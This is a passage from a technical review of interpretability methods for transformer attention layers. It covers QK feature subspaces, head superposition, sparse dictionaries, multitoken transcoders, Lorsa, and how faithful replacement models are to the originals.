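where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over many examples. Whatever is the same in both conditions cancels. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ gives the feature's directions in query space and key space, and the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of the total squared size estimates how many dimensions it takes up.

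Unlike the directions from the QK matrix, these directions lie inside the head. Rotating the head's coordinates rotates them too, so they still pick out the same part of each query. But stretching the coordinates can change which directions the method finds.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a single trained head for which they knew the answer. Each of 16 positions held one of ten labels and two hidden variables. A separate "selector" vector encoded one position's hidden variables in a different way, and the head had to attend to that position and return its label. The heads had 8 or 16 dimensions, and most got 99% of the answers right.

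When the head had enough dimensions for both variables, the method recovered the right number for each. Swapping two positions' key coordinates in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from the original position to the other one, while swapping them in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect. When the variables together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented them in overlapping directions and the method no longer recovered the number of dimensions for each.

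The toy heads also split each variable into independent parts, although the researchers had defined it as one unit. Lee and colleagues take this as a warning that the features humans define may not match the units the model uses.

They next applied the method to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. Some heads in Llama attend to the items on a list that belong to a requested category. For each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, the method found a single dimension. Swapping coordinates in the resulting five-dimensional subspace moved attention between categories, such as from a fruit to an animal, far more than swapping coordinates in a random subspace did. Some attention stayed on the original items, so these heads probably also use features that the method missed.

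Another experiment used prompts that place nine objects in labelled boxes and then ask which box holds the jam, for example. A model could find the box by its place in the order (jam came second) or by the object's identity. In nine heads that often attended to the right box, the order signal usually took up two or three dimensions and the identity signal nine or ten. Swapping either signal moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

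Because a score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could also split it into a part due to order, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the head relied more on identity than on order. Both parts also added somewhat to the scores of wrong boxes, which the final attention weights might not show. If the order and identity subspaces overlap, the split depends on which part the analyst removes first.

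### From signals to neurons

Neither method attributes signals to individual neurons. ACC++ graphs contain embeddings, heads and whole MLP layers, and a trace stops at an MLP layer because the method doesn't identify what caused the layer to write its signal. Contrastive covariance doesn't trace signals back to upstream components.

Splitting an MLP layer's signal takes little extra arithmetic. If the layer wrote a signal along $u_k$ at the destination, neuron $u$ supplied

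$$a_u\,(u_k \cdot w^{\text{out}}_u)$$

of it, and these amounts add up exactly to the layer's total (along with a constant bias). Ranking the 3,072 neurons of a layer in GPT-2 small takes one dot product each. For the boxes, an analyst could use the part of each neuron's output that reaches the order subspace of the query, to find the neurons that told the head the jam came second.

Splitting a layer into neurons only if ACC++ selects it would miss important neurons in any layer where their contributions cancel. Treating every neuron as a component from the start avoids this. For a head in GPT-2 small's last layer, doing so gives about 2.2 million neuron-direction pairs per position, far fewer than the billion or more neuron pairs that contribute to the same score.

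Greedy removal would then need care, because it removes the largest positive contributions first. If three neurons contribute 5, −3 and 1, removing the 5 alone may push the attention weight below the threshold. The trace would include only that neuron and omit the −3 that partly offset it.

In GPT-2's "Jack and Kelly" circuit, attention heads wrote the signal on "Kelly". A list of the neurons contributing to the signal at that token might therefore be short or empty, and the analyst would again have to trace those heads back to earlier positions.

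## Replacing attention layers with sparse, interpretable ones

Most of the methods so far keep the model's own heads and divide up what they do. But if several heads share one function, even an exact division doesn't assign that function to any one head. Some researchers therefore train a substitute for the whole attention layer, made of many more and much simpler parts, and study the substitute.

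### Functions shared between heads

An attention layer may perform more functions than it has heads by spreading each function over several heads, with each head taking part in several functions. This idea, called head superposition or attention superposition, comes from an analogy with neurons.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists evidence that individual attention heads are often hard to interpret on their own. One attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them. "Successor" heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", also complete acronyms. Two groups found features in attention outputs that several heads produced jointly.

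The first two observations are weak evidence because, as Luger and colleagues argued, a head can have many functions without sharing any of them with other heads. The features that several heads write together are better evidence, although heads could also write the same feature because they are copies of each other.

Sharing complicates the question of which head carried a connection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature has an activation of 1 on both "Sally" and a comma. Head 1 divides its attention equally between the two and adds what it reads to the answer. Head 2 divides its attention equally between the comma and a default token without the feature, and subtracts what it reads. The comma's two contributions cancel, leaving a total of 0.5, all from "Sally". According to the head loadings, head 1 carried the entire connection from "Sally" and head 2 carried none of it. But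 without head 2, the comma would contribute as much as "Sally". The loadings are correct, but copying from "Sally" and ignoring the comma takes both heads.

### Dictionaries for attention outputs

An early alternative to analyzing individual heads was to train a sparse autoencoder on the output of a whole attention layer. In 2024, researchers did this for every layer of GPT-2 small and applied the results to the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues had found that the S-inhibition heads receive a pointer to where the repeated name first occurred, but had not determined what form the pointer takes.

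Three features from layer 5 mattered most at the second mention of the name. Two were active when the first mention came before "and", as in "Bob and Alice", and one was active when it came after. All three came mainly from the same induction head, so a list of heads would have been the same in both cases.

The researchers then tested this explanation on the model without the dictionary. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second mention with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra filler text. When the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and", the model kept about 93% of the logit gap, measured relative to zeroing these outputs. Changing only "and" to "alongside" reduced this to about 43%. This agrees with later work by Franco and colleagues, who found that a name mover detects the second item in a pair.

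The dictionary was much less reliable in layers 0, 7 and 8. Replacing the attention output of any one of these layers with its reconstruction noticeably reduced the logit gap, while doing the same in layers 1 to 6 hardly changed it. The S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, so the researchers couldn't follow the circuit to the end.

This type of dictionary can't explain where heads attend. Jermyn and colleagues add that its features aren't tied to fixed heads, since the heads' contributions vary from prompt to prompt.

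### Paired dictionaries for queries and keys

In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey studied why heads attend where they do. For layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, they trained one dictionary to produce the queries of all 12 heads and another to produce the keys, with 2,400 features each. They trained the dictionaries mainly to reproduce the attention pattern, so the features didn't need to capture differences between scores that the softmax nearly erases. Only 14 to 20 features per dictionary were active at a time.

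Any query feature could interact with any key feature in any head, so each layer has about 69 million possible interactions. Wynroe and Sharkey trained a mask over them with a penalty for each one it kept, which left 25,000 to 51,000. Much of the reduction came from features that never activated, which made up 80–95% of both dictionaries. But the mask also removed 80–90% of the interactions between the remaining features.

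In layer 10, a key feature for names interacted with several query features, including one for titles that a name should follow. Each head responded to these to a different degree. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that "moving a name" may be several tasks divided among heads, which could explain why GPT-2 small has so many name movers. Another query feature, which was active very often, effectively turned several heads off by making them attend to the start of the text.

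The reconstructed attention patterns recovered almost all of the model's performance. This is a weak test, because removing a layer's attention pattern doesn't harm the model much. Wynroe and Sharkey also found many of the features and pairs extremely hard to interpret.

### Anthropic's six questions

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn et al., 2025) divides the problem into six questions and compares its results to what a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

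| Question | What they found |
|---|---|
| Do heads in one layer share functions? | Yes, to a significant extent |
| Does a function combine where to attend with what to move? | Probably |
| How many dimensions does a function move? | No typical number |
| How many dimensions does it use to match queries with keys? | Unsettled, but one per feature seems too few |
| Do functions extend over several layers? | Yes, on the evidence of two layers |
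| How do attention patterns form? | Still the main open problem |

They first tried to answer most of these questions at once by training a wide attention layer with many heads to reproduce the output of an ordinary one. A penalty kept each head simple:

$$\left(\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV}\rVert_*\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1.$$

Here $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the matrices of the head's QK and OV circuits, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values.

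The limits on $\beta$ ensure that the penalty separates unrelated functions without breaking up a single one. For example, with $\beta = 0.75$ and singular values of 1, four unrelated rules of the type "keep … in mind" have a total penalty of 4 in separate heads but $(4 \times 4)^{0.75} = 8$ in one head. An induction function that matches along four dimensions and copies along four also has a penalty of 8 in one head. Dividing it into four heads, each of which matches along one dimension and copies along all four, raises the total penalty to $4 \times 4^{0.75} \approx 11.3$.

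The wide layer learned some recognisable heads, including ones for induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues think their training setup was the most likely cause. They had no clear measure for comparing their many design choices, so they turned to simpler experiments.

### Multitoken transcoders

In a multitoken transcoder, each feature is active at source positions and travels to the destination along a learned mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. The activation of feature $i$ that arrives at position $t$ is

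$$\sum_{s \le t}\;\sum_h \lambda_{i,h}\, \alpha_h(t,s)\, f_i(s),$$

where $f_i(s)$ is its activation at source position $s$, $\alpha_h(t,s)$ is the attention weight of head $h$ in the original model, and $\lambda_{i,h}$ is the learned share of that head. The shares are the same on every prompt, unlike the head loadings that Kamath and colleagues compute for each edge. They can also be negative. Many features combine positive attention to the current token with negative attention to the previous one.

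Jermyn and colleagues trained such transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns, including one that attended to surprising inputs, such as the 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several often drew on the heads in nearly identical proportions.

To measure how much heads share functions, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. Any restriction tends to worsen the fit, so the quality of the features is more informative than their number. The single-head features were more likely to connect seemingly unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues call this a moderate update towards head superposition.

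To test whether functions span layers, they trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which contained the clearest induction heads. One autoencoder for both layers needed about half as many active features as two separate ones with the same error. They consider this significant evidence that functions do span layers. However, value vectors are computed from the residual stream. If a feature remains in the stream from layer 4 to layer 10, heads in both layers can read it, and a shared autoencoder would need fewer active features even if the heads used that feature for unrelated purposes.

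Multitoken transcoders take their attention weights from the original model, so they can't explain those weights. To explain them, Jermyn and colleagues began a separate experiment in which each query feature could interact with only one paired key feature. When each feature used a single dimension, the team struggled to reproduce the attention patterns faithfully with few active features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, no matter how many features the team provided.

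### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, which He and colleagues developed at Fudan University in Shanghai, also replaces an attention layer with a much wider one. But its parts, here called Lorsa units, are simpler than ordinary heads. Unit $h$ collects a single number $z_h$ from earlier tokens and writes it along a single direction:

$$z_h(t) = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_h(t,s)\,(w^V_h \cdot x_s), \qquad \text{output}(t) = \sum_{h \,\in\, \text{top } K} z_h(t)\, w^O_h.$$

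At each token, only the $K$ units with the largest $z_h$ write anything.

Ideally the queries and keys would be one-dimensional as well. However, performance dropped sharply when they were smaller than those of the original heads, so He and colleagues kept the full size. To limit the cost, they made groups of units share the same query and key matrices. The sizes for the two models they studied were:

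| Per attention layer | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate query-key pairs of matrices | 96 | 256 |
| Units active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

A group of 64 units in Pythia is almost the same as an ordinary head with 64 head coordinates, except that only the top units act. This restriction gives the units a privileged basis, which Yu and Ananiadou's "attention neurons" lack.

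Lorsa receives the same input as the original attention layer and learns to produce the same output, with the squared difference between their outputs as the loss. He et al. trained a Lorsa for every layer of both models.

### How much of the layer Lorsa reproduces

Reconstruction error is the part of the original output that the substitute fails to produce. It is usually measured as the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the variance of the output. In one comparison, Lorsa left 11.3% unexplained when training started from random query and key matrices and 11.2% when it started from the original model's matrices. At 11.3%, the typical error vector is about a third as long as the typical distance between an output and the average output, since $\sqrt{0.113} \approx 0.34$.

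When He and colleagues kept the original query and key matrices fixed throughout training, the error rose to 12.4%. They conclude that Lorsa's queries and keys capture something that the original matrices don't.

Lorsa generally has a higher error than a sparse autoencoder on the same attention layer, partly because its task is harder. It has to predict the layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an autoencoder is given the output it has to reproduce. The two errors tend to be large on the same tokens, and He and colleagues suspect a common cause, such as very rare features or parts of the output that aren't sparse.

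Most of the units never became active, despite an extensive search for better settings. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) traces part of this problem to the initial weights. Attention outputs occupy only a small part of the residual stream's dimensions, but random initial directions are chosen without regard to this. Initializing each group of units within the dimensions that one original head uses, with that head's queries and keys, sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved reconstruction.

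### What the units do

One Lorsa unit in layer 5 of Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". Its four parts have separate explanations:

- Its query responds to the current token, for example "thank".
- Its key looks for "you" after the same token earlier in the text.
- Its value reads features for "you" and "your".
- Its output makes the model more likely to predict "you".

The source neurons are easy to find because a neuron with activation $a_u$ and output direction $w^{\text{out}}_u$ contributes exactly $\alpha_h(t,s)\, a_u\, (w^V_h \cdot w^{\text{out}}_u)$ to $z_h$.

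In the original model, two induction heads in layer 5 split the function of the "you" unit almost equally. He and colleagues made the same calculation for every unit in Pythia-160M, working out how much of its output each original head supplied, and counted the heads needed to account for 90% of that output. About half of the units needed one head, a quarter needed two, and a quarter needed three or more. In their main text, they put the share of units spread over several heads at about 25%, which fits these counts only if "several" means at least three.

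A connection can be attributed to a single head for about half of the units, while for the rest it is divided among heads, and the list of their shares depends on the learned units and the 90% threshold.

In Llama, six units bring the two numbers to the last position of "36 + 62 =". For the first number, one unit responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and one to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three, but even in the substitute layer no single unit carries that number. For the second number, the units respond to a last digit of 2, to numbers from 55 to 99, and to numbers from 38 to 63, so only 62 fits.

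Other units resembled known attention heads, often in a narrower form, such as induction for last names. Some attended from every later token to words on one topic, such as the presidency. The version He, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented at ICLR adds induction units that work on individual characters instead of whole tokens.

To test whether people could understand the units, He and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe them and then use the descriptions to predict their behaviour on other text. They ran 24 comparisons across Pythia's layers, each with 100 Lorsa units and 100 sparse-autoencoder features. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Scores for both methods fell in deeper layers.

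### Complete Replacement Models

Replacing the MLP layers with transcoders and the attention layers with Lorsa gives every part of the model that computes something a sparse substitute. These Complete Replacement Models were introduced in February 2026, according to the news list of *Llamascopium*, OpenMOSS's software package. *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, on the interpretability tools website Neuronpedia, lets anyone generate circuit graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. According to its labels, each layer has about 16,000 Lorsa units, with 64 active at each token.

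In a complete replacement model, information can move between positions only through a Lorsa unit or an error term, so each route appears as a series of nodes, unlike in Ameisen and colleagues' graphs. A transcoder feature contributes to a unit just as a neuron does, and the unit then contributes to later features through its output direction. This separates layers as Kamath and colleagues' checkpointing does, but without residual-stream features and their approximate gradients through MLP layers.

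QK tracing explains attention by listing, for each Lorsa unit, the top "marginal" contributors, which are single features on the query or key side, and the top "pairwise" contributors, which are combinations of a query feature and a key feature. The pairs are needed because, as in the "Aunt Mary Sue" example, single contributors can't show which features work together. Units in a group share an attention pattern, though, so the pairs can't explain why one unit in the group was active and another wasn't. That depends on what each unit reads through its value direction.

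Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, present the familiar Dallas and Austin example as a graph for Qwen3-1.7B with Lorsa units. A reader can select a unit that connects two positions and see which features caused it to attend there. They do not interpret the graph's steps or test them by intervention, so it demonstrates the tool but is not evidence about how Qwen finds the answer.

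He and colleagues had already traced a circuit in a two-layer model after replacing all its MLP and attention layers. They alternated between following contributions through the units and finding the feature pairs behind each attention score. This gave a clear graph of induction, but the model was too weak to show anything more interesting. In their main study, early attempts to find Lorsa units that affect one another's queries or keys failed, although the textbook induction mechanism depends on such connections.

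### Whether the explanation applies to the original model

The main objection to all these methods is that the graph describes the substitute, which may reach the same answer in a different way from the original model. The substitute's error might also contain the part that matters, because the fraction of variance unexplained is an average over all directions and many texts. An error of 11% could include most of a weak signal that decides between two names. The dictionaries for GPT-2's attention outputs worked well in the middle layers but damaged performance on the indirect object task in layers 7 and 8, which shows that this risk is real.

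The objection applies especially to questions about where a model attends. He and colleagues found that Lorsa fits better with its own queries and keys than with the model's, so QK tracing explains attention weights that the original heads never computed. We also can't tell from the error whether the learned pattern is right. Training from random matrices and training from the original ones gave almost the same error, so if the two runs learned different reasons for attending, both explanations would look equally good.

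Researchers often put a replacement layer's error back in. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes doing this for transcoders by adding the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's output as a constant for each prompt. The resulting "local" replacement model behaves exactly like the original, but only on that prompt. The constant guarantees this match, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right. Including the error does show how much the transcoder leaves unexplained, because the error becomes a node in the graph.

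A fairer test leaves out the error and compares the predictions of the original and replacement models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tests transcoders this way in models of four sizes, measuring the share of prompts on which both models rank the same next token first and the divergence between their probabilities. In the smallest, 0.6-billion-parameter model, the predictions agreed on 98.7% of tokens. The paper argues from this figure that poor transcoders can't explain why it found no circuit for one task at that size. This is a reasonable use of the test, but it covers only MLP layers, and two models can agree on the next token for different reasons.

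Interventions link Lorsa more directly to the original layer. He and colleagues used path patching to find the Lorsa units that matter for a task, removing one unit's output and measuring how the prediction changes as the effect spreads through the residual stream and the MLP layers. As with head coordinates, an effect shows that the unit's direction affects the later layers, but not that the original layer computes the unit's output the way Lorsa does. The rediscovery of known heads is stronger evidence on this point, because other researchers had identified those heads in the original models.

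The work on "and" is the best answer so far to the problem of reconstruction error. The researchers used the dictionary to form a hypothesis, then tested it by editing prompts for the unmodified GPT-2 small, where reconstruction error couldn't affect the result. An equivalent test for the "you" unit would be to run the original model with the earlier "thank you" changed to "thank them" and check whether the two heads that share the function stop promoting "you". Supporting the QK explanation would also require changing only the token before "you" and finding that both heads attend to "you" less.

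Another option is to change the model instead of approximating it. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) addresses the same problem, that circuits for simple tasks can involve hundreds of interacting heads and MLP layers, by training a model further to make its attention sparse. The attention weights in the explanation are then the ones the model uses. The drawback is that the explanation applies to the retrained model, so researchers have to show that this model still works like the original.
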